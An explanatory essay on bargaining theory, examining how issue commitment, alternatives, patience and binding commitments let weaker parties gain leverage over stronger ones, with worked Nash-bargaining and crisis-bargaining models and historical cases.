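# Issue Commitment as a Source of Bargaining Power in Unequal Negotiations

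## The puzzle and the main concepts

Issue commitment is how much a party to a dispute values its preferred outcome relative to its other aims. It shows in what the party will sacrifice to get that outcome. It offers one explanation for negotiation results that total resources would not predict, as when a small state, a small firm or an aid agency holds its position against a far stronger opponent and gets much of what it wants. Scholars of war usually speak of resolve, the willingness to keep accepting losses in a dispute.

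Caring a great deal about an issue does not always help a negotiator. A buyer who cannot imagine living anywhere else tends to overpay for the house once the seller notices. Anyone who argues that commitment gives a negotiator power therefore has to explain why it so often does the opposite. Much of the confusion comes from using the word "commitment" for several different things.

### How the weak get anything

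*Power and Negotiation* (Zartman and Rubin, 2000), a collection of nine case studies of talks between countries, begins with an old question: "How can weaker parties negotiate with stronger parties and still get something?" In *The Lion and the Lamb* (Tufts Magazine, 2010), Jeswald Salacuse recalls that the head of a large Indian university once told him and his colleague Jeffrey Rubin that such a negotiation is a conversation between a lamb and a lion, which usually ends badly for the lamb. But Salacuse and Rubin examined numerous cases and found that some small countries had done surprisingly well.

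Whether a weak party's success in a negotiation is puzzling depends on how power is defined. One common definition equates power with resources. Under that definition the success is puzzling, though not rare, since Zartman notes in *Justice in Negotiation* that parties with an overwhelming advantage in resources frequently do well in negotiations but also frequently do badly. Another common definition treats power as the ability to move a party in an intended direction. Zartman objects that the only proof of this ability is the result, so whoever wins counts as the more powerful party and, by definition, a weak party can never win.

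Suppose a village council gets a mining company to reroute a road. On the ability definition the council must have been the stronger party all along, which tells nobody why the company gave way, or whether the next village should expect the same. Clements (2018), in *The Frontlines of Diplomacy*, a study of how aid agencies bargain with armed groups, warns of the same trap from the other end, where an analyst calls the agencies weak merely because they got the smaller share. (Salacuse himself defines power as the ability to influence the other side's decisions. By that definition his successful lambs were lions.)

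Zartman and Rubin reject both definitions. They define power as an act by which one party tries to move another in a desired direction. Such an act may draw on resources and produce concessions, but it is distinct from both. An exercise of power can therefore fail, and a party with very few resources can succeed. The definition has the merit of preserving the puzzle, but it does not explain why some acts work and others do not.

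Zartman and Rubin also draw the bolder conclusion that unequal parties negotiate more efficiently than equal ones, because each side knows its role, while equals waste time maintaining their status. Their cases offer only weak support for this. Six of the nine are talks about trade, aid, water and the environment between a clearly stronger side and a clearly weaker one. The only two between equals are armistice talks, one between Mali and Burkina Faso and the other in the Korean War. People ending a war might well take longer than people settling an aid package, whatever the balance of power between them. Some experiments also support the claim, but an efficient deal can still be a poor one for the weaker party, so the claim does little to answer their opening question.

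### Aggregate power, issue power and tactics

Part of the puzzle goes away once power is no longer treated as a single quantity. Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, uses political scientist Robert Dahl's phrase "lump-of-power fallacy" for the assumption that one overall measure of power is enough. Two states can be grossly unequal in arms but much less so in trade or diplomacy. Habeeb (1988), in *Power and tactics in international negotiation*, had already built a framework that separates what a party has in total, what it can use in the dispute at hand, and what it does.

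Aggregate power is a party's total resources, such as money, arms, population and legal authority, regardless of the issue being negotiated. For states, *Diplomatic negotiation* (Meerts, 2014) also includes factors such as location, natural resources, technology and the stability of the political system. Meerts reads Habeeb as saying that aggregate power is necessary but not sufficient to explain the results of negotiations. Anyone who compared only aggregate power would have wrongly expected the United States to prevail over Vietnam, and Britain over Iceland.

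Issue power is the power a party has over the specific matter in dispute. An enormous army does not obviously help Turkey or Russia in talks with Italy on economic cooperation, and Meerts judges Italy to be the stronger party if the talks are about modernising Russian car factories. Issue power has three parts: alternatives, control and commitment.

A party's alternative is what it gets if there is no agreement. The worse the alternative, the more the party will concede to avoid it. Hopmann's *Asymmetrical bargaining in the conference on security and cooperation in Europe* identifies unequal losses from failing to agree and unequal resources as the two likely causes of lopsided outcomes. Aid agencies can have very bad alternatives. Clements's *Overcoming Power Asymmetry in Humanitarian Negotiations with Armed Groups* (2018) describes how the United Nations refugee agency suspended its work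 in Bosnia in early 1993, and the UN Secretary-General immediately overturned the decision. The agency could no longer walk away, so the armed groups it was negotiating with had less reason than before to fear that it would.

Control is a party's ability to bring about its preferred outcome without the other side's cooperation. Meerts gives the example of the American diplomats held hostage in Iran. Militants outside the government's control held them at first. Once the government took custody of them, it had something to negotiate with, even though the United States was far more powerful overall. A party with complete control also has an ideal alternative to agreement, since it gets what it wants even if talks fail. But a party can have good alternatives without control. A supplier with many other customers, for example, can sell elsewhere but cannot control what this customer decides.

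Tactics are what a party does to change these quantities. Clements finds that aid agencies' tactics work by strengthening the agencies' own alternatives and commitment, weakening the armed group's, and making the group more dependent on a deal. On this view, tactics are more a way of changing issue power than a separate source of strength.

Clements gives Habeeb's three elements as alternatives, dependency and commitment, while Meerts lists control instead of dependency. Meerts's list covers more, because a party that depends on its opponent is mostly a party with poor alternatives, so dependency overlaps with the first element.

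### Commitment from aspiration and commitment from need

The accounts differ most on what commitment means. For Clements, it is how much a party desires its preferred outcome. Meerts describes it as how far a country will go in using what it has, for instance by weakening its economy for the sake of its military strength. A published summary of Habeeb's book refers to commitment "to achieve a settlement".

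A party that badly wants its own terms holds out for them, while one that badly wants a settlement on any terms gives way.

Clements reports that commitment in Habeeb's sense can be positive or negative. A natural explanation is that commitment can come from aspiration or from need. Suppose a party could end up with a deal on its own terms, a deal on the other side's terms, or no deal. Its commitment comes from aspiration when it much prefers its own terms to the other side's, which makes holding out worthwhile. Its commitment comes from need when it much prefers a deal on the other side's terms to no deal, which makes holding out frightening. Both preferences can be strong at once, so an observer who sees only how strongly the party feels will not know which is driving its behaviour.

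Aid agencies are again the hard case. As Clements writes, they enter negotiations out of necessity. They need access to people whom an armed group controls, while the group needs little from them in the short term. As hunger and illness grow, so does the pressure on the agencies to concede. A medical charity in Myanmar accepted one restriction after another because it cared too much about its patients to leave, when hundreds of them might have died without it.

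Commitment can help a weaker party by creating what Habeeb, quoted by Clements, calls an "asymmetry of attention". The weaker party can put a disproportionate share of its people, money and time into the one dispute that matters most to it, while its opponent has many others to deal with. On that issue the two may then be evenly matched, or the weaker party may be ahead. Clements's own example is less persuasive than the idea. Public commitment by the UN's leaders to the Bosnian operation strengthened the refugee agency's standing as a negotiator, but their support was also help from an ally, so the case does not show whether the agency gained from commitment or from having an ally.

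A weak party can also benefit from its opponent's commitment, in this case the stronger side's need for a deal. Clements cites Zartman and Rubin, who advise the weaker side to find out how much the other side's leaders want an agreement and to try to make them want it more.

### Caring about an outcome and being bound to a position

A binding commitment is a step that makes a later concession impossible or damaging for the party that takes it, whatever that party feels about the issue. For example, an official with no opinion on a tariff is bound if the law forbids her to sign below a certain rate. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, and Dutta (2024) models it formally, with a penalty for backing down from a demand.

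Ruth and Martin want to rent the same flat, and another applicant has offered the landlord 1,000 a month. Ruth would pay up to 1,500 rather than lose the flat, so any rent between 1,000 and 1,500 leaves both her and the landlord better off than no deal. If the landlord sees how much she wants it, the landlord will ask for close to 1,500. Martin wants the flat just as much, but his lender will call in his loan if he signs a lease above 1,200, so his range stops there. Even a landlord who knows how much Martin wants the flat can't get more than 1,200 from him.

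So a landlord can exploit Ruth's issue commitment but not Martin's binding commitment, at least over the rent. *Power in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, warns that negotiators quickly run into problems when they are more firmly tied to an agreement than the other side is. Ruth is in exactly this position.

Martin's protection also has a drawback. If the rival applicant goes up to 1,250, Martin loses a flat for which he would gladly have paid more, and Ruth keeps it. The lender's cap also helps him only if the landlord believes in it, and landlords have heard such claims before. In formal models, a party that never accepts less than a fixed demand is called an obstinate type, and a party's reputation for firmness is the probability others assign to its being obstinate. A bluffer with a good enough reputation can do as well as someone who is truly bound.

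Ruth's attachment can become a strength if her situation changes. Suppose she already lives in the flat and the landlord wants to raise the rent. She would rather go through a year of tribunal hearings than pay the increase, and he would have to go through them too, paying lawyers and collecting no extra rent. She could give in at any time, but because she has possession, her willingness to hold out now costs him money. She is as attached to the flat as before, but she has a better alternative to a deal and more control over who lives there. This is why it is hard to predict who will win from an estimate of issue commitment alone.

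### Other reasons why a weaker party might win

A weaker party that cares a lot about an issue and wins may have won because it had better alternatives than its size suggested, not because it cared. Salacuse points out that during the Cold War, small states bargaining with one superpower could make a deal with the other, or threaten to.

The weaker side may have had the better strategy. Salacuse found that small countries that made the first proposals did better than those that waited for the stronger side to name its terms, and that some gained by linking issues, for example by asking for access to the American market when the United States wanted a military base. The weaker side may also have had help from allies. Egypt under Anwar Sadat cultivated the United States as a way of influencing Israel, which Salacuse credits with leading to the peace treaty of 1979.

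Another possible explanation is that the stronger side was not paying attention. According to Long, gaps in attention, political will and perception are among the things that can partly offset a gap in material resources. Attention and political will are different. A government that has studied an issue and decided that it matters little has low issue commitment, so the commitment explanation still applies. A government that would care about the issue if it noticed is distracted, and its opponent's advantage may last only until a senior official takes notice.

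The literature offers two further explanations. Zartman argues that parties have to agree on a principle of fairness before they can settle details, so even a side with few resources can veto terms it considers unjust. The structure of the negotiation may also matter. In 2001 the United States, over the opposition of its own drug companies, agreed that developing states could override patents under certain conditions to protect public health. A post on an LSE blog attributes this concession to the structure of the negotiation, but the concession could also be explained by how much public health meant to those states.

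### What would tell commitment apart

Evidence of commitment must be independent of the outcome. Otherwise the explanation repeats the circularity Zartman criticized, by inferring the weak party's commitment from its success. Zartman holds his own theory to the same standard, requiring separate evidence of a shared sense of justice before using it to explain an agreement. *Power dynamics in negotiation*, a 2005 article in a management journal, separates the benefits a party obtains from the power it could use, the power others think it has and the tactics it chooses. Applied to commitment, this means looking at costs the party had accepted, money it had set aside, or other aims it had given up before anyone knew the outcome.

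A weak party that turns down an offer better than anything it could get without a deal would be strong evidence against the alternatives explanation. Zartman thinks that weaker parties under great pressure often do prefer continued conflict to a settlement, and he concludes that alternatives leave many outcomes unexplained. But an analyst can easily misjudge what a party's alternative was worth to it. A cleaner comparison holds the alternatives constant and varies the commitment. An experimenter can do this by design, while a historian has to find the same two parties in two disputes that mattered to them to very different degrees.

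A skilled negotiating team should do well on minor issues as well as vital ones, so if a small state succeeds mostly on the issues it cares about most, skill alone is a poor explanation. This test is biased against skill, though, because people prepare harder for issues they care about, and better preparation may be one way commitment works.

Timing provides most of the useful evidence on whether allies or distraction explain a weaker side's success. If the stronger side gave way only after a third party stepped in, the third party deserves at least part of the credit. If the stronger side's senior leaders took personal charge of the dispute and still conceded, they were not distracted. Distraction is the probable explanation when the weaker side's gains disappeared as soon as those leaders took an interest.

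The stronger side's aim matters too. A compliance-dependent aim is one that the stronger side can reach only if the weaker side changes its behaviour, such as getting a government to alter its laws, as opposed to seizing an island. If commitment gives the weaker side bargaining power, it should matter most in disputes over compliance-dependent aims, because the stronger side can't get what it wants while the weaker side would rather suffer than comply. Readiness to suffer may change very little when the stronger side can take what it wants without the weaker side's compliance.

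The most stubborn obstacle is the selection effect, the distortion that arises because people observe only some disputes. A weak party that cares little about an issue usually gives in early, and no one records the dispute. The weak parties on record are therefore mostly committed ones, and the famous cases are mostly those in which the weak party won. A fair test must also include committed weak parties that lost. Clements describes such a case in Angola, where aid agencies wanted to distribute relief according to need. The rebel movement UNITA demanded an equal share for its own territory, where the need was far smaller, and the talks broke down.

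## How caring more about an issue changes the terms of a deal

In a mathematical model of bargaining, an analyst can change only how much the weaker party cares and work out how the terms change. This can show which kinds of caring ought to help a weak party, and how, but not that real negotiators behave this way. In the model, the weak party's intensity of feeling helps it less than one might expect, and the strong party's indifference helps it more.

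### Splitting the surplus on a single issue

Suppose a small supplier and a large manufacturer have 100 to divide. Without a deal the supplier would have 10 and the manufacturer 40. That makes 50 between them, so a deal creates a surplus of another 50. If they split the surplus equally, the supplier ends up with its original 10 plus 25, which is 35, and the manufacturer gets 65. The general formula is:

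share = own alternative + bargaining weight × surplus

A party's bargaining weight is the fraction of the surplus it captures, and the two weights add up to 1. The formula builds on a 1950 solution by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. The weighted version raises each gain to the power of that side's weight. If the supplier has weight w and alternative d, and the manufacturer has alternative e, the supplier's share x maximises (x − d)^w × (100 − x − e)^(1 − w). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives x = d + w(100 − d − e), the formula above.

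Commitment affects a deal by changing how much having no deal is worth to the committed side, which can improve or worsen that side's terms. Suppose the supplier will go bankrupt without this contract, so that no deal is worth −20 to it. The surplus grows to 80, because a deal now also prevents the bankruptcy, but the supplier gets only 20. Suppose instead that its owners care so much about fair prices that they value refusing a bad offer for its own sake, and no deal is worth 30 to them. The surplus shrinks to 30, but the supplier gets 45.

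| Supplier's position | Worth of no deal to it | Surplus | Supplier's share | Manufacturer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate for a contract | −20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 10 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Refuses on principle | 30 | 30 | 45 | 55 |

With equal bargaining weights, each one-point drop in the value of the supplier's alternative lowers the supplier's share by half a point. If the supplier's weight were only 0.3, the same drop would lower its share by 0.7 points. A poor bargainer therefore depends more on its alternative than a good one does.

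There is also a limit to how much commitment to a principle can help the supplier. If walking away is worth more than 60 to the supplier, the two sides' alternatives add up to more than 100, and no agreement can leave both better off. Just below that limit, the supplier gets favorable terms but gains little from the deal. If walking away is worth 58, for example, the supplier gets 59 from a deal, a gain of only one point.

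Valuing the prize more changes the terms only if it changes how a deal compares with no deal. If the supplier comes to value every unit of money twice as much, with or without a deal, its gain doubles under every possible division, and the division that was best before is still best.

### Patience, fear and the bargaining weight

An equal split is only a convenient assumption. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) derive each side's weight from impatience. In their model the two sides take turns making offers, and each would rather have a given deal today than tomorrow. When the gap between offers is very short, a side's weight is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the supplier discounts future money at 7% a month and the manufacturer at 3%, the supplier's weight is 3/(7 + 3), or 0.3.

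Need therefore weakens a party's bargaining position by worsening its alternative to a deal and by making it impatient. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the effect of impatience with the sale of a house worth £50,000 to its owner, Aruna, and £70,000 to a buyer, Mohan. If they are equally patient, they probably settle on £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for somewhere to live and Aruna is in no hurry, he might pay £69,000.

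A party with resolve has an advantage because it tolerates delay more easily than its opponent. This advantage can be very large. In one version of Binmore and colleagues' model, each round of haggling costs each side a fixed sum. The side with the lower cost gets almost the whole surplus, however small the difference between the two costs.

But the party that cares most may also be the one that most fears losing the deal. Muthoo shows that when talks might collapse for reasons outside anyone's control, the more risk-averse side gets less of the surplus. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which each side chooses how tough to be and extra toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. Commitment can therefore raise a party's bargaining weight by making it patient or lower it by making it afraid of losing the deal, and theory alone doesn't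 show which effect is larger.

### Alternatives that nobody would use

A serious problem with the split-the-surplus formula is that people often apply it to the wrong kind of alternative. Suppose another buyer makes Aruna a firm offer of £59,000. If we treat this offer as her alternative, the formula gives a price halfway between £59,000 and £70,000, or £64,500. Muthoo argues that the price should stay at £60,000. Mohan is already willing to pay that much, so he can ignore Aruna's empty threat to sell to someone else for less. If the rival offered £65,000, Mohan would have to match it, but he would have no reason to pay the £67,500 that the formula gives.

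Under the outside option principle, an alternative that a party can take up only by leaving the talks affects the deal only if it is better than what the party would get anyway. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this principle against the conventional formula in *An outside option experiment* and report that the principle predicted their subjects' deals well compared with the formula.

The principle makes a large difference to the supplier. Two equally patient parties with no other options would split 100 evenly. The supplier's alternative of 10 and the manufacturer's of 40 are both worth less than 50, so if each side has to walk out to get its alternative, neither alternative affects the deal and the supplier gets 50 rather than 35. The supplier would still get 50 if its alternative fell to −20 or if its owners' commitment to the issue raised it to 30. The owners would need to value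 refusal at more than 50 before the manufacturer had to offer more.

Muthoo gives the example of a thief who has stolen a million dollars and has to bribe the policeman who caught him. The bribe is half a million, however long the prison sentence would be. The threat of prison doesn't weaken the thief's bargaining position, because the policeman gains nothing by reporting him and so would never do it.

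This seems too comforting a description of most weak parties. An aid agency's patients get sicker while the talks go on, whether or not anyone walks out. What a party receives during the dispute is its inside option, and a poor inside option weakens that party. Aruna would do better if she enjoyed living in her house while she haggled, an advantage Ruth had once she was living in the flat. The formula is a reasonable guide when "no deal" means living with the dispute, or when outside events might end the talks, but a poor one when "no deal" means a threat to leave that nobody would carry out.

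### Trading one issue for another

A weak party usually negotiates over more than one issue. Suppose a small state and a large one are bargaining over two issues, A and B, and each would get zero without a deal. The small state puts a fraction a of its total value on A and the rest on B, while the large state puts a fraction b on A. The small state's bargaining weight is w.

If the small state gets a fraction x of A and y of B, its payoff is ax + (1 − a)y. The large state gets b(1 − x) + (1 − b)(1 − y). The weighted Nash solution maximises

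[ax + (1 − a)y]^w × [b(1 − x) + (1 − b)(1 − y)]^(1 − w)

If A matters relatively more to the small state than to the large one (a > b), a unit of A is worth a/(1 − a) units of B to the small state but only b/(1 − b) units of B to the large state. Both gain when the small state trades B for A at a rate between these two values, so trading stops only when the small state has no B left or has all of A.

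If the small state has no B left, y is zero and the expression becomes (ax)^w × (1 − bx)^(1 − w). The factor a^w multiplies the result by the same amount whatever x is, so it has no influence on which x is best. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

w/x = (1 − w)b/(1 − bx), so x = w/b

The small state's share of A, w/b, cannot exceed 1, so this requires b ≥ w. If a > b, giving the small state any of B at that point would lower the product, so it gets none of B.

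With w = 0.3 and b = 0.3, the small state gets all of A. With b = 0.6, it gets half. In both cases the large state gives up 0.3 of its own total value, and the small state takes that 0.3 in the form of A. How much of A this amounts to depends on how much the large state cares about A. The small state's intensity leads it to take its gains on A, but doesn't change how much the large state loses by conceding it.

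How much the small state cares about A changes the deal only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose b = 0.6. If the small state puts 0.59 of its value on A, it gets none of A and three-quarters of B. If it puts 0.61 on A, it gets half of A and none of B. Going from 0.61 to 0.95 gets it no more of A, though it values its half more.

The trade is also very good for the small state. If the two states had split each issue 30–70, the small state would have got 0.3 of its total value and the large state 0.7. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the small state gives up B, takes all of A and ends up with 0.8. The large state still has 0.7, so the small state captures the entire gain from trading. The large state shares in that gain only when it cares so little about A that b falls below w. With b = 0.1, for example, it concedes A and keeps 0.9.

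If A were the only issue, the small state would get 0.3 of it. It gets the rest by giving up something the large state wants more, which a party with only one demand may not have. The result also depends on the assumption of zero payoffs without a deal. If the large state could keep 0.4 of its total value without a deal, the small state's share would fall to w(1 − 0.4)/b, which is 60% of A instead of all of it when w and b are both 0.3. Researchers have since tested predictions like these on European Union decisions.

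When trades are impossible, caring more can be a disadvantage, because nobody needs to offer anything to a party that cares enough to solve the problem alone. In *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, Parson and Zeckhauser (1995) model two countries that cause the same pollution. The larger, Alpha, has three times the population of the smaller, Beta. The model excludes side payments and links to other issues. Because more of the harm falls inside Alpha's borders, Alpha makes larger cuts even without an agreement, and Beta benefits from them without giving anything in return. Beta can be better off with no agreement than with the cuts that would be best for the two populations together.

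### When the alternative is a fight

In some disputes, failing to reach a deal means a fight that either side might win and that costs both something. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard model. Two people have $100 to divide, but each can choose to pay $20 for a 50% chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person, so neither accepts less than $30, and any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. Such a range always exists in the model, because a fight wastes money that the two could have shared.

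For an unequal pair, let p be the weak side's chance of winning. Each side has its own cost of conflict, c, and its own value for the issue, v. Fighting is worth pv − c to the weak side and a share s of the issue is worth sv, so it prefers a deal if s is more than p − c/v. The strong side expects (1 − p)v − c from fighting and keeps (1 − s)v in a deal, so it prefers a deal if s is less than p + c/v. The weak side's share must therefore lie between

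p − c/v for the weak side and p + c/v for the strong side

The important quantity is c/v, a state's cost relative to its stake. As Fearon notes, a state with little to gain has a high ratio even if it expects to suffer hardly any damage.

Suppose p is 0.1. A weak side with c/v of 0.4 has a minimum of −0.3, so it would rather surrender the whole issue than fight. If it cares twice as much, c/v falls to 0.2 and the minimum rises to −0.1, but it would still surrender everything to avoid a fight. If it cares so much that the cost of conflict no longer matters, the minimum reaches 0.1. Caring even more cannot raise the minimum further, because the weak side would still have only a one in ten chance of winning the issue in a fight.

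The effect of the strong side's attitude has no such limit. If its c/v is 0.05, it will concede at most 0.15. If its c/v is 0.6, because the issue is minor or the fight would be expensive, it will concede up to 0.7, even though it would win a fight nine times out of ten.

What the weak side gets within that range depends on how the two sides bargain. If the strong side can make a final offer, it offers the minimum, and even a weak side with unlimited resolve gets only 0.1 of the issue. If the weak side can make the final offer, it asks for 0.7, and its own resolve makes no difference. If they split the surplus equally, a weak side with unlimited resolve gets 0.4, halfway between 0.1 and 0.7, while one with a c/v of 0.4 gets 0.2. Resolve then increases the weak side's share, but most of that share still comes from the strong side's reluctance.

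Resolve can get the weak side past the ceiling of 0.1 if it changes p itself. Fearon lists a population's willingness to fight a long war among the things that affect the war's course. A guerrilla army that won't stop fighting may have a much better chance than its equipment alone would give it. The effect is similar when the strong side's aim depends on the weak side's compliance. If winning battles doesn't bring compliance, the weak side's chance of keeping what it cares about was never as low as 0.1.

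### Issues that won't divide

Some issues can't be divided in practice, even if dividing them on paper is easy. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Two princes could in principle have alternated on the throne, but nobody seems to have proposed it.

He doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature. States can add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could even draw lots, which Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. When states can't make such deals, he thinks the reason is usually domestic politics. Nationalism, for instance, has made it harder for leaders to trade land than it was for seventeenth-century princes.

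When an issue can't be divided, the weak side's intensity again affects the outcome in the two-issue model. With w = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the small state would get half of A if A could be divided. If A must instead go whole to one side and neither will accept a lottery, maximising the same product gives the small state all of A if it puts more than about 0.73 of its total value there. Below that figure, it gets none of A and three-quarters of B. The large state loses 0.6 of its total value by conceding all of A, compared with 0.3 by conceding half, so only a very strong preference by the small state justifies the full concession. A party that cares intensely about one issue therefore has some reason to insist that the issue can't be divided, whether or not that is true.

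### Why every party claims to care

The example so far assumes that each side knows what the other wants. In practice, the manufacturer has little more than the supplier's word that its owners would rather refuse than accept a low price. If walking away is worth 10 to the supplier but the manufacturer believes it is worth 30, the supplier gets 45 instead of 35. Any supplier can claim to be willing to walk away, whether or not it is true, so the manufacturer should expect to hear this from every supplier, including those desperate for a deal.

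In the two-issue model, a small state that already cares more about A than the large state does gains nothing by claiming to care even more. If its bargaining weight w is greater than a, it gets all of A and (w − a)/(1 − a) of B, so it can gain by understating its interest in A. With w = 0.5, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, it gets a sixth of B, and pretending that a is only 0.2 would raise that to three-eighths. The large state, by contrast, can gain by exaggerating its interest in A. When w is 0.3, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, it gives up half of A instead of all of it if it can convince the small state that b is 0.6.

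Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, works out what a strong state should demand when it doesn't know how resolved its target is. The target is either tough or soft, and a tough target has a lower cost of fighting relative to the stakes. Unlike an obstinate type, a tough target will accept a good enough deal. Suppose the strong state would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, and that war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a soft one 0.3. A tough target will give up as much as 0.7 of the issue to avoid war, while a soft one will give up as much as 0.9.

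The strong state can demand 0.7 of the issue and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.9 and risk a war, which is worth 0.5 to it on average. If the chance that the target is tough is one half, demanding 0.9 yields an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, the same as the safe demand. The strong state therefore demands 0.7 if it estimates that chance at more than one half, and 0.9 if it estimates less. A soft target that can push the estimate above one half keeps 0.3 of the issue instead of 0.1.

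A truly tough target gains nothing here from being believed, because war and the safe deal are both worth 0.3 to it. They are equal because the strong state makes a final offer that leaves the target no better off than fighting. If the target could capture some of the surplus, it too would benefit from a reputation for toughness.

Resolved targets face smaller demands in this model, so they are more likely to give in to them. Sechser therefore warns that giving in is poor evidence that a state lacked resolve, because the strong side may have moderated its terms beforehand.

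A claim of toughness conveys no information when every target has a reason to make it. Suppose the strong state demanded 0.7 from targets that called themselves tough and 0.9 from the rest. Every target would call itself tough, so the strong state would learn nothing and go back to its original estimate. Targets that really were tough could not convince it by saying so. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements cost nothing and the strong side doesn't choose its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever the other side says, and the risk of war stays the same too.

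Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Allies can be as sceptical as enemies. Slantchev (2005) tells his students in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* that, during the Cold War, the French doubted the United States would risk nuclear war for Paris and built their own nuclear weapons.

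A party that wants others to believe it is committed has to do something that a less committed party would be unwilling to do. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Muthoo borrows an example from Schelling, in which union officials stir up their members over a $2 wage so that the officials cannot safely return with $1.60. This turns a claim about what the members want into a binding commitment. If management has done something similar with its shareholders, the likely result is a strike that neither side wanted.

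Even a party that isn't committed may fight to appear committed. Sechser adds a possible second dispute to his model. If the second dispute is worth half as much as the first, after allowing for the chance that it never happens, the soft target that would have given up 0.9 now refuses any demand above 0.8. It is willing to fight over the first dispute so that the strong state will take it for a tough target in the second.

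Finland in 1939 may have been a committed party that its opponent misjudged. Stalin wanted islands and border territory to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators tried to find the Finns' limit by pointing at a map and asking repeatedly, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns refused to bargain this way. According to Fearon, a main reason was that they didn't trust Stalin not to use any concession to press for more. On Sechser's account, Stalin barely changed his original demands because he believed Finland would not dare to resist him. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more territory than he had first asked for.

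## Models of bargaining with a side that may never concede

A party that can't prove how much it cares can instead get better terms by making itself unable to concede, so that its opponent no longer has to guess how it feels. The union officials who stirred up their members over a $2 wage did this. Economists have since worked out how much such a party gains, and some of the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to win by stubbornness.

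### Giving up the freedom to concede

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows his limit, so he can't credibly claim that he is unable to pay more. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and lets the seller see it. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price.

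The buyer needed neither wealth nor skill to do this. Schelling argues that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". For example, a government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse a more capable one. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

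Few people can arrange such a bet, but many can send a delegate with fixed instructions. If a board authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller cannot get a higher price by persuading the agent. American officials negotiating over tariffs may do better when Congress has set their limits by law and won't reconvene in time to change them. Without those limits, other governments may believe the officials would rather concede than end the talks.

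A public pledge works by making it too embarrassing for negotiators to concede. They can bring this about by arranging for critics to call every small concession appeasement. Both the opening demand and the final terms have to be public for this to work, so an opponent with no public of its own may insist on secret talks.

A party's other disputes can also bind it. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would hurt it with all the rest, while an employer with one plant and one union has no such argument. Schelling argues that the party with more negotiations under way has the advantage. This works against weak parties, because large organisations usually have more negotiations under way.

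Principles can also make a demand credible. Nobody believes that a wage demand of $2.07½ an hour is final, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. But a union can defend a cost-of-living rule that happens to produce $2.07½, because breaking the rule once would discredit it. A party that cares about a principle can therefore commit itself in a way that a party haggling only over money cannot.

These devices can fail. The seller of the house could find the man who took the bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it, since the bettor will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. An opponent can also supply an excuse for retreat. If an employer shows that "productivity" in a union's pledge has several meanings, the union can accept less and claim to have kept its word.

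### When both sides bind themselves

A negotiator who makes a binding commitment leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a breakdown. If both sides commit, neither has that chance. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a culture where "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. Each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, in which case there is no sale.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, credits Vincent Crawford with the first formal version of Schelling's idea, in 1982. In Crawford's model, each side stakes out a position before it knows how hard it will be to retreat. If the positions clash and both sides then find retreat too hard, they deadlock, even though both would have preferred a deal. Each side may still sensibly take that risk, because the other might be able to back down. Dutta, in *Bargaining with uncertain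 commitment*, uses a similar structure to study how far such disagreement extends.

Pei's one-round version shows how wasteful this can be. Two sides divide a gain worth 1. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share. If only one side commits, it gets the share it named. If both commit to shares that add up to more than 1, both get nothing. If neither commits, they fall back on the existing division. A side that commits has no reason to demand less than everything, because a flexible opponent will yield everything and a committed one will leave both with nothing anyway.

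Suppose the fallback is an even split, the commitment cost is 0.05, and each side values shares at face value. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), each side commits with probability 0.9. Both commit, and so collide, 81% of the time, and each side expects 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both stayed flexible. In two other equilibria, one side commits and the other lets it take everything. The sides' resources do not determine which one gives way.

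James Fearon extended the argument to international crises in a 1994 article on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. In his model this damage grows as the crisis continues, and the side whose leader would suffer more is less likely to back down. Observable differences in military strength, or in how much the two sides care, have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both governments took them into account before entering it. A small country with a free press could therefore outlast a large one whose leader can back down unnoticed.

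Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that a powerful state can use military preparations to get better terms and lower the risk of war, provided it doesn't underestimate how much its opponent has at stake.

### When each side might be obstinate

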